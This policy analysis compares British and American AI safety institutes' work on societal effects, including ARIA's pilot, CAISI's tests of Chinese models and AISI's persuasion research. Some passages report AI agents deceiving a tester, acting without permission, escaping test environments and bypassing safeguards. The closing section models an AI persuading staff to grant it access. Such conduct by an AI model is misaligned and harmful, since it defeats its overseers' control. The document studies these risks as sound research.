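AISI published tests without a societal component well before ministers took bias out of its remit, so the politics of 2025 can't fully explain its turn towards security. The American institute helps to separate what politicians changed from what was already happening, because it tested some of the same models and in January 2025 came under a government much less sympathetic to the idea of AI safety. Two countries are too few to establish an international trend, and the institutes in France, Japan and elsewhere may have taken a different course.

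NIST, the measurement laboratory that houses the American institute, had a programme for studying AI as ordinary people use it. NIST ran this programme outside the institute from the start.

### ARIA: testing AI with its users

The central question of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, according to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, is "What actually happens when people use AI?" In May 2024, NIST described ARIA as an "internal NIST effort" that would inform the work of the US AI Safety Institute (NIST, 2024). The programme was partly a response to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

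Staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and outside associates planned the ARIA pilot evaluation. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) lists Rumman Chowdhury as one of the associates. She had left her post as a research director at AISI by that February.

ARIA tests applications, meaning finished products such as a travel assistant, at three levels. The table shows how each level worked for a meal planner in the pilot.

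| Level | Who talks to the application | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | An engineer running a fixed script | Ask how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease |
| Red-teaming | People trying to make it break its rules | Try to get a recipe that contains a forbidden ingredient |
| Field testing | People using it as they might at home | Plan a meal around one's own diet and preferences |

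Model testing resembles AISI's automated capability evaluations, and red-teaming resembles its tests of safeguards. The tests that AISI and the American institute ran together in 2024 included nothing equivalent to field testing. Field testing can reveal problems that scripted tests miss, because real users ask vague questions, change their minds and misread answers.

NIST tests only the applications that companies submit. Companies also provide information about their safeguards and how they govern their use of AI, and they may ask to remain anonymous. This arrangement suits a laboratory that needs companies' cooperation to improve measurement methods, but it is less suited to protecting the public, because a company with a harmful product can decline to take part.

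Early on, NIST proposed in *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* to score applications on all seven characteristics that its risk management framework expects of trustworthy AI, including privacy and the management of harmful bias. NIST also planned a small competition to develop measures of societal impact using data from the pilot, according to its *AI Evaluations*.

### What the pilot measured

The pilot was narrower. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them on three everyday tasks, each standing in for a more serious risk. Discussing a television series without giving away the plot tested whether an application could withhold information, as it would need to with private or dangerous material. Meal planning stood in for risks from personalisation, "such as harmful bias",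 and travel planning for the risk that AI confidently states falsehoods.

Harmless tasks make it easier to recruit volunteers and to test the method without exposing anyone to dangerous material. But the stand-in for bias is a poor one. A planner that suggests peanuts to someone with a nut allergy has ignored an instruction, which is different from treating one group of people worse than another. To test for bias, NIST would have had to vary who was asking and compare the answers, as AISI did with career advice in 2023.

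After the tests, seven annotators assessed 508 conversations. NIST (2025) defines a violation as an application releasing forbidden content or withholding permitted content. In the judgements that NIST labels "calibrated", annotators found violations in 49 of 267 cases, or about 18%. This isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the red teamers were trying to cause violations.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team turned these judgements into scores. The team converted each answer or label to a number from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. They then summarised the numbers for each question, combined the questions, and averaged the testers' result with the annotators'. For example, the field testers' answers about the television application came to 5.00 and the annotators' labels to 3.58, which gives 4.29 for field testing. The overall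 score is the highest of the three levels' scores, so a good result at one level can't offset a bad one at another.

| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

These scores can't be used to rank the applications, because each application did a different task and NIST had not yet worked out the margin of error. Comparing the levels within one application is more informative.

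The meal planner did badly on the script and fairly well with real users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that the annotators caught, that the model may handle isolated scripted questions poorly, or that the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, such as fixing the product if satisfied users are missing its faults, or changing the test if the script is unrealistic. The high score also came from a small sample, so it may be partly due to chance.

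The television guide had the opposite problem. Field testers found it unhelpful and incomplete but reported no spoilers, while annotators who assessed the field tests gave it 3.26 for violations. The testers may have missed spoilers, or the guide may have withheld information it should have given them, which annotators also counted as a violation.

Only 19 field testers contributed to these results, too few to represent the public. The pilot's bigger limitation as societal research is that the published scores cover only validity and reliability, roughly whether an application does its job and keeps doing it. NIST also asked field testers whether they trusted the application, whether they could rely on it, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Annotators noted whether the application's answers could come across as confident or persuasive. None of this counted towards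 the scores, although it is the part of ARIA closest to the work of AISI's Human Influence team.

Even if NIST had scored those answers, they would not show how the applications affect people, because the pilot had no control group and participants answered the questionnaires only after each task. Someone who trusts a travel planner after using it may have trusted it just as much before. ARIA therefore falls between a capability evaluation and AISI's experiments. It is sociotechnical because it studies an application together with its users, but it mainly measures how well the application works for them.

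The programme has also produced research that NIST did not publish. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days trying to break AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an ARIA event that NIST ran with Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways to break the systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The results were still unpublished in 2025, reportedly for political reasons. If that is right, politics affected which findings reached the public, but the programme continued, and NIST released the pilot report in November 2025 under the Trump administration.

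In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, listed in NIST's *Search Publications by*. NIST officials hope that others will adapt the approach. Mark Przybocki, who presents NIST's AI programme, told GovCIO Media & Research in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that it needed to balance methods that work everywhere with tests for particular settings. A hospital or benefits office could use such a method to learn how its own clients fare, if it recruits more than a few of them.

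### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

While ARIA was getting started, the US AI Safety Institute concentrated on frontier models. In 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for joint research on how to evaluate "capabilities and safety risks", according to NIST's announcement. Later that year it tested Claude and o1 with AISI, but the tests did not include a societal domain. Biden was still president, so the next administration can't have caused the omission.

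The change of government threatened the institute, which survived, but on different terms. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) discussed the prospect that layoffs would gut it. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had recently praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing.

The terms changed first for outside researchers. In early 2025, NIST sent a revised agreement to the consortium of companies, universities and other organisations it had set up to work with the institute. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a WIRED story republished by EMEA Tribune, the new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. It also dropped the development of tools for labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from. It replaced these with a request to prioritise "reducing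 ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

This only partly resembles the British change. Officials in Washington dropped fairness but asked researchers to work on a more openly political kind of bias. An institute that followed that instruction would have to decide what counts as ideological, which is the sort of judgement Peter Kyle said he wanted AISI to avoid.

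The agreement set out what NIST wanted from its partners and did not forbid NIST's own staff to study fairness. The ARIA pilot report, published months later, still contained the instruction describing the meal task as a stand-in for harmful bias, so any effort to remove the subject from everything NIST published was incomplete. A university deciding what to propose to the consortium would still have noticed which subjects had been dropped from the agreement.

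In June 2025 Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses "SI" where one would expect "AI", even for ordinary commercial systems, so the new name doesn't mean that the center studies only systems more intelligent than people.

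That mandate directs CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI must also assess foreign AI systems and their adoption, look for hidden malicious behaviour in those systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The mandate includes no equivalent of AISI's research on emotional attachment and does not mention fairness.

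"Demonstrable" is a reasonable standard for a public body, but national security better explains the choice of subjects, as it does for AISI. Researchers have demonstrated bias in hiring software and hospital models many times, whereas much of the concern about biological weapons relates to what future models might enable.

CAISI has also moved closer to the centre of government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would transfer to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help run CAISI. AISI had moved to the Cabinet Office that July. Both governments may have wanted their testers closer to decision-makers as models became more powerful. But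 research on loneliness or discrimination is unlikely to come first when one of the officials in charge is responsible for cybersecurity.

### Testing Chinese models for state narratives

CAISI has studied one apparently societal subject, whether Chinese models repeat the views of the Chinese Communist Party. This work follows from President Trump's AI Action Plan, which required CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence" from their use.

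In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The ratio alone doesn't show how often users would encounter these narratives, which may be rare even in the DeepSeek models' responses.

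CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It asked the model questions in four languages and calculated the average share of party talking points that its answers agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, gives a share of about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low shares in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI expanded its set of questions between the two evaluations.

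Because of the language gap, testing only in English would have missed most of the problem, and testing only in Chinese would have exaggerated the danger to most Americans. CAISI calls the result a measure of censorship, but agreeing with a government's position is different from refusing to discuss a subject. The two may affect users differently, because users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing.

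This counts as societal research because a popular chatbot that repeats a state's false claims could distort what many people believe. Like AISI's work on persuasion, it is societal research even though it appears under a security heading.

CAISI measured what the models wrote but did not test whether reading it changed anyone's mind, so the work is a capability evaluation applied to a political subject. An experiment like AISI's on persuasion could measure that effect by having people discuss a topic such as Taiwan with a Chinese or an American model.

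CAISI collected some evidence on use, in the form of download counts. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own. These counts are a crude form of deployment monitoring and have the same weakness as the download figures in Stein's study of AI agents.

The choice of subject is also one-sided. CAISI tested American models for comparison, but only on narratives from China. A general study of political influence would ask every model about several governments, including the American one, and about domestic political disputes. Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". One of CAISI's aims is to support the adoption of American AI abroad, so it has an interest in finding that Chinese products are worse.

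Despite that interest, CAISI has published results that favour Chinese developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) found the model cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried could hijack an agent running on that Chinese model.

Those two 2026 evaluations cover technical ability, cost, security and safeguards, and neither reports a test of political narratives. CAISI may have run such tests without publishing them, and foreign influence remains in its mandate. But if it has stopped running them, it has dropped the part of its published work on Chinese models that dealt most directly with public beliefs.

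### What remains in late 2026

CAISI still does some work on how AI affects people, under the heading of adoption. In 2025 it held three workshops and reviewed the literature on how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The resulting report (NIST, 2026) records repeated calls for guidance on field studies and on tracking incidents. ExecutiveGov lists the report's six categories of monitoring, which include human factors (such as how people interact with a system) and societal impact (the large-scale consequences of using AI). It also reports that researchers know little about feedback loops between people and AI, in which each changes the other's behaviour over time.

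This overlaps with the agenda of AISI's Societal Resilience team, but CAISI was identifying the problems of monitoring, while AISI has gone on to collect data itself. NIST presented monitoring as essential for "confident, wide-spread AI adoption", and British ministers had given a similar justification for their systemic safety grants.

According to NIST, CAISI is also consulting until February 2027 on a draft about how to evaluate "uplift", which usually means how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Uplift studies often need randomly assigned human participants, as in AISI's productivity pilot. If CAISI becomes good at using these studies to test whether AI helps novices with dangerous tasks, it will have many of the skills needed to study persuasion or dependence, though whether it does so depends on its mandate.

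The consortium is also active again after a long silence. FedScoop noted that it had grown from about 200 members to about 280 but that it was unclear what it had been doing. In 2026 NIST renamed it and, as The National (2026) reported, gave it new goals that include AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. NIST is also restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Existing members don't have to reapply but must sign an amendment accepting the changes.

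In a March 2026 description of its work, NIST (2026) listed CAISI separately from the Information Technology Laboratory, which houses ARIA. It gave CAISI five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, making AI deployments secure, and protecting American AI from adversaries. People appear in this list mainly as potential users of AI.

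The British and American institutes left societal effects out of their joint tests in 2024, and both governments withdrew support for fairness research in early 2025. AISI then set up its Societal Resilience team and expanded its experiments on influence, while CAISI announced nothing comparable. If American political pressure led to the British renaming, it can explain this difference only if ministers in London were content to change the wording and let the scientists carry on.

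A simpler explanation is that the two bodies were set up differently. AISI already had people studying societal impacts when ministers redefined its work as security, whereas NIST left that research to a laboratory that already studied how people use technology. This arrangement may have protected ARIA when the politics of the US institute changed. It also meant that ARIA, which observed volunteers using AI for tasks such as planning meals, was separate from the programme that tested the most powerful models on tasks such as breaking into computer networks, and that the two studied different systems.

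### A network for measurement

The institutes also work together. In November 2024 the US government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Britain and the United States proposed a new name, which the other members rejected, but the network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. After the change, it published a list of key practices and open questions for measurement.

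The new name drops both "safety" and "institutes" and does not add "security". It may have been easier for governments with different politics to accept because it describes a method and leaves open what members should measure, which could be a model's hacking skills or its effect on teenagers. A shared method is useful in either case, because institutes that phrase their questions or grade the answers differently will get different results from the same model.

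Recent cooperation between AISI and CAISI has centred on hacking. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, another model from Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they asked it to carry out a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes published these results a week after the model's release and just before Moonshot AI was due to let anyone download it.

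No institute could run a month-long study of attachment on that schedule, so joint work on societal effects would need a separate timetable and models already in use.

If several institutes ran the same experiment in their own countries, they could find out which effects are general and which vary by location. AISI recruited adults in the UK for its main experiments on persuasion and attachment, and people elsewhere may respond differently to a warm chatbot or a stream of political facts. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking show that a model's behaviour can also change with the language.

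## How much weight societal research carries beside frontier testing in 2026

Unlike its American counterpart, AISI has kept its own researchers on societal questions, but that doesn't mean it pays much attention to their work. AISI was unusually busy with security in 2026, with new hacking tests, AI agents that misbehaved during testing, and a dispute over access to unreleased models. Its publications, spending and effect on other people's decisions give some idea of how much attention societal research still received.

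### A count of AISI's 2026 posts

The AI Security Institute published 41 posts on its blog between 1 January and 26 October 2026. The table sorts each post by its main subject, judged from its title and summary. A post counts as societal if it is mainly about how people use AI, how AI behaves toward its users, or how it affects their work. Announcements of partnerships, grants and policy proposals go under "organisation", whatever their subject.

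| Subject | Posts | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and crime | 9 | Tests of new models' hacking skills, and the fraud framework |
| Model behaviour and safeguards | 9 | Cheating in tests, sabotage, and ways around safeguards |
| Testing methods and engineering | 9 | Software for evaluators, and secure test environments |
| Organisation | 8 | Partnerships, grants and joint statements |
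| Societal research | 4 | *RealityTest*, sycophancy, agent tools and productivity |
| Chemistry and biology | 2 | Whether safeguards on biological AI tools hold |

Societal research is therefore a small part of the blog, at about 10% of the posts, or 12% excluding the eight on organisation. Under a stricter rule, only the productivity pilot would count, because it alone measured AI's effects on people. A looser rule would add the fraud framework and the partnerships with Microsoft and ElevenLabs, bringing the total to seven posts, or 17%.

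The share has not shrunk, though. Counted the same way, one of 23 posts in 2024 and three of 33 in 2025 were about society, so the share rose after ministers renamed AISI and then stayed at about a tenth. These numbers are small, and one of the 2025 posts set out plans instead of results. The societal posts were also unevenly spread in 2026. After *RealityTest* on 8 June, none of AISI's next 18 posts was about society, while several were about agents that had acted without permission.

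The AI Security Institute's blog is a poor guide to the research it publishes elsewhere. One post covers all three experiments in the *Science* persuasion study, and it counts the same here as a post about a tool for reading test transcripts. The contest with debaters and the month-long attachment experiment appeared as academic papers, and neither had its own post by late October. The institute had filed only three posts under Human Influence by early April 2026, and the team's December review was the sixth.

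Other teams also publish papers without a post, such as AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks, and AISI keeps much of its biology work secret. Correcting for all these gaps would raise the amount of societal research, but might not raise its share by much. Even so, AISI's home page still featured the persuasion study as one of three selected works in October 2026, ten months after it came out.

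### Money and staff

AISI doesn't publish its budget or headcount by subject, so grants offer the best comparison. The Alignment Project has £27 million, part of it from outside partners. If its first 60 projects use all of that money, they will average £450,000 each, more than twice the £200,000 maximum grant for a systemic safety project.

The Challenge Fund paid for at least one societal project. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, produced with the University of Westminster, lists the fund as its source of support and examines how to classify misinformation and the harm it does. Full Fact had criticised the renaming, and the subject is close to freedom of speech, which ministers had said AISI would not focus on. The political limits therefore seem to have been looser for outside researchers than the announcement implied.

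Research on people can cost little in participant payments. Participants in the attachment experiment earned £12 an hour. Ten minutes of conversation every weekday for four weeks adds up to 200 minutes, or £40 a person. For 2,028 people, that is about £81,000, plus whatever they earned for filling in questionnaires. The £81,000 is roughly 0.1% of AISI's annual budget and less than one senior researcher can earn there in a year.

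Staff time and ethical review probably limit societal research more than participants' pay does. A few researchers with modest funds can run some of the largest experiments in the field, so a small budget would not prove that AISI neglects the subject.

### Who uses the findings?

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) security work has visibly helped developers make their models safer. According to its research agenda, AISI tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's conversations for dangerous material, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have cited AgentHarm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

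None of the results that AISI posted on named models in 2026 covered human influence. Its posts on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 covered hacking, and its post on GPT-6 Astra covered unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. When system cards mentioned AISI's contribution in 2025, it was generally a test of safeguards, dangerous capabilities or misalignment. AISI may have given developers findings on influence privately.

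Part of the reason is practical. Gausen ranks five methods for studying influence by how demanding they are. Testers can check whether a model refuses to manipulate people, have it talk to a simulated user, ask experts to provoke it, analyse records of real conversations, or run randomised experiments. The first two are the most common because testers can repeat them regularly. But they measure only the model's side of the conversation, and a model's influence also depends on the user, the length of the conversation and the setting.

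A short testing period justifies leaving out experiments on people, but not leaving out tests of influence altogether. *RealityTest* supplies written questions that a tester could put to any new model. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* proposes measuring how often a model tries to persuade someone of something harmful, whether or not it succeeds. This needs no volunteers, and it would catch attempts that fail on most people but might sway a vulnerable few. AISI could add such results to its reports on new models with little extra work.

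No developer appears to have publicly credited a product change to one of AISI's studies of people. Developers do change products for related reasons, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o after users complained. That was a year before AISI announced its sycophancy paper.

The next chance for the AI Security Institute (AISI) to influence developers is *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a paper it published on 12 October 2026. Three weeks earlier, Burnham had promised the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for building the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The paper addresses risks that now emerge "during AI development itself". AISI says it does not want to impose requirements, though its recommendations could later inform formal standards.

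A focus on unreleased models suits research on containment and hacking better than research on companionship or elections, since most people use a chatbot only after its release. Research on how models influence people would still be relevant if a model under development tried to manipulate the staff supervising it.

AISI clearly has the Prime Minister's attention. Its directors briefed him at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The part newspapers covered was about keeping control of AI. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

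MPs had similar priorities. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, which is also a common argument for societal research. But it blamed damage to trust on incidents in which agents broke out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. The chapter on digital rights in its report takes up two pages, while the gaps in Britain's rules on AI take up 14. Evidence on attachment or persuasion could help to fill one of those gaps, the lack of a definition of harms and acceptable risks.

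No British law or official guidance appears to rest on one of AISI's societal studies. The European and Californian rules that require AI systems to identify themselves came before *RealityTest*. It may be too early for the research to have shaped policy, as most of the large studies are less than 18 months old. Some findings also give lawmakers little to act on. For example, chatbots persuade people largely by supplying facts, which few politicians would want to ban.

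### Is persuasion a severe risk?

Developers and regulators disagree about whether persuasion belongs in the same class as weapons and hacking, and several have changed their minds.

| Framework | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023: persuasion is one of four tracked risks | April 2025: persuasion is no longer tracked |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024: no category for manipulation | September 2025: harmful manipulation added |
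| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | November 2024 draft: manipulation and large-scale discrimination both listed | July 2025: manipulation kept on the list of specified risks, discrimination removed from it |

OpenAI's framework determines which abilities could stop the company from releasing a model until it has adequate safeguards. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, it said it would address persuasion through its rules for users, its policy on how models should behave, and investigations of covert influence campaigns. Under the framework, OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is severe and its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

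AISI's results partly support that decision, because most of the AI's effect on opinions in the debating experiment faded within months. But an election result or a payment to a fraudster can be permanent even if the people who were persuaded later change their minds.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, set a threshold for models that someone could use to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A ten-point shift in opinion about tax would probably fall well short of that threshold. DeepMind attributed the new category to its own research on manipulation.

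The EU code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must assess harmful manipulation along with weapons, hacking and loss of control. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is no longer on the list of risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI signed three months after dropping persuasion from its own framework, and so accepted a duty to assess manipulation.

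The EU's code and AISI divide risks in much the same way, counting manipulation as severe but not discrimination. This similarity makes it less likely that AISI chose its subjects purely as a concession to Washington, since Brussels was under different political pressures. It doesn't show that AISI influenced the EU, which finished its code before AISI had published any of its large persuasion experiments.

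### Does research on users help prevent a catastrophe?

AISI justifies its work on influence partly by the danger of losing control of AI. Gausen argues that other threats, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it), can succeed by influencing a person. She also calls human influence under-researched in AI safety. Tadepalli warns that an AI system that cannot yet act in the world could convince people to act for it.

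To succeed in such a scenario, the AI has to reach someone with the access it lacks, persuade that person to use that access, and avoid detection by colleagues and by software that monitors the AI. Research on influence addresses the persuasion. In the summer of 2026, a model tried to deceive a real person during one of AISI's cyber tests. AISI called a set of behaviours that included this one "novel and potentially deceptive", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026).

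A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that AISI's experiments are relevant. The participants were mostly ordinary adults paid to chat about politics or their feelings. They had no secrets to guard, no reason to expect an attack and little to lose by agreeing. An engineer who controls access to a model's weights has training, written procedures and colleagues who check the work. A change of a few points on an agreement scale is almost no evidence of whether that engineer would break the rules.

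A more sceptical paper, *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, concludes that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat at present, and that a misaligned AI could not easily rely on it. It suggests that people who want to reduce AI risk could work on more useful defences. But it also calls for more research on long-term influence and dependence on AI companions, which AISI's attachment experiment began to provide.

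According to the AI Security Institute's December review, incidents and reports show that attempts at influence happen, but not how effective they are, why they work or how they might develop. Researchers need experiments to find that out, and they can reasonably start with people who are easy to recruit.

There is also an important difference between winning an election and escaping from supervision. A campaign has to move thousands of voters, most of whom will ignore its messages. Simon points out that getting people's attention is difficult, but staff who work with an AI agent all day already read what it writes. The agent may also need only one of them to give in. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 200 would succeed is

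1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. Real attempts would not be independent, because someone who spotted the trick could warn the others. Still, a success rate that would be useless to a campaign could be dangerous in a company with many employees.

We can't tell from AISI's published experiments whether the true rate is 1%, 10% or close to zero. They measure average changes in opinion, while this threat depends on how often someone takes a forbidden action. The donation experiment comes closer because it measured behaviour, but participants weren't breaking a rule by giving away a few pence.

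A more relevant experiment would recruit people who review code or approve access requests and randomly assign them to receive harmless but improper requests from an AI or a human. Many companies already test their staff similarly with fake phishing emails. The experiment would be a natural next step for AISI, whose agenda includes using its expertise on influence to study social engineering in cyber-attacks. Until AISI publishes such work, its research on influence is better evidence about the public than about the people who guard AI systems.

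### Marginal, mainstream or confined to security?

Societal research is a small part of AISI's work but probably not a marginal one. It makes up about a tenth of AISI's posts, a share that did not fall after the renaming, and a marginal team would be unlikely to run experiments of this size or publish in *Science*. Other parts of the record do suggest marginalisation. Societal research is missing from AISI's published results on new models and has no credited effect on any law or product. Between mid-June and late October 2026, AISI's blog had several posts about agents that had acted without permission but none about society.

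The case that the work has become mainstream rests mainly on AISI's plans, in which two of the six risk domains concern people and institutions. Google DeepMind and the EU also now treat manipulation as a severe risk. Ministers have started to talk about resilience too. Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, reports that the minister for AI considers testing insufficient and wants countries to build their defences. But countries could meet that aim by improving their protection against hacking, without studying loneliness or persuasion.

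Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, makes a stronger argument for studying AI in use in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*: some risks appear only after companies and public bodies have started using a system. AI already shapes decisions on welfare, healthcare and tax, sometimes before anyone has explicitly approved its role. Testing before release will miss many of these problems, however good it becomes.

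The remaining possibility, which best explains the choice of topics, is that AISI kept societal research only where it could present the subject as a security risk. Persuasion can threaten elections and help an AI escape supervision, emotional dependence can leave people open to manipulation, and payments by AI agents can destabilise markets. Bias, the subject that disappeared, had no comparable security argument. If AISI had simply lost interest in society, all these subjects would probably have declined together.

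"Security" can be stretched to cover almost anything, which weakens this explanation. AISI has studied whether chatbots inform voters as well as search engines do and whether AI helps people draft technical specifications, and it has paid outsiders to examine privacy in companion apps. None of these subjects is closely tied to national security. It seems more accurate to say that a security argument protects a subject from cuts and gives research on it a way to influence policy, while work on other subjects continues if it is small, cheap or done outside AISI's own teams.

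AISI's purpose came up for debate again in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether it was still fit for purpose and described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can no longer take early access to models for granted and should develop roles that depend less on that access. They suggest that it support British companies that check AI systems, and study how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff or turning AISI into a research funder. AISI has relied on grants for much of its societal research, so following that advice would leave its own teams with more to do.

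Losing access also gave AISI a reason to value its research on people. In September, when the White House made its request, AISI's researchers and their university partners could still follow up the debating experiment.
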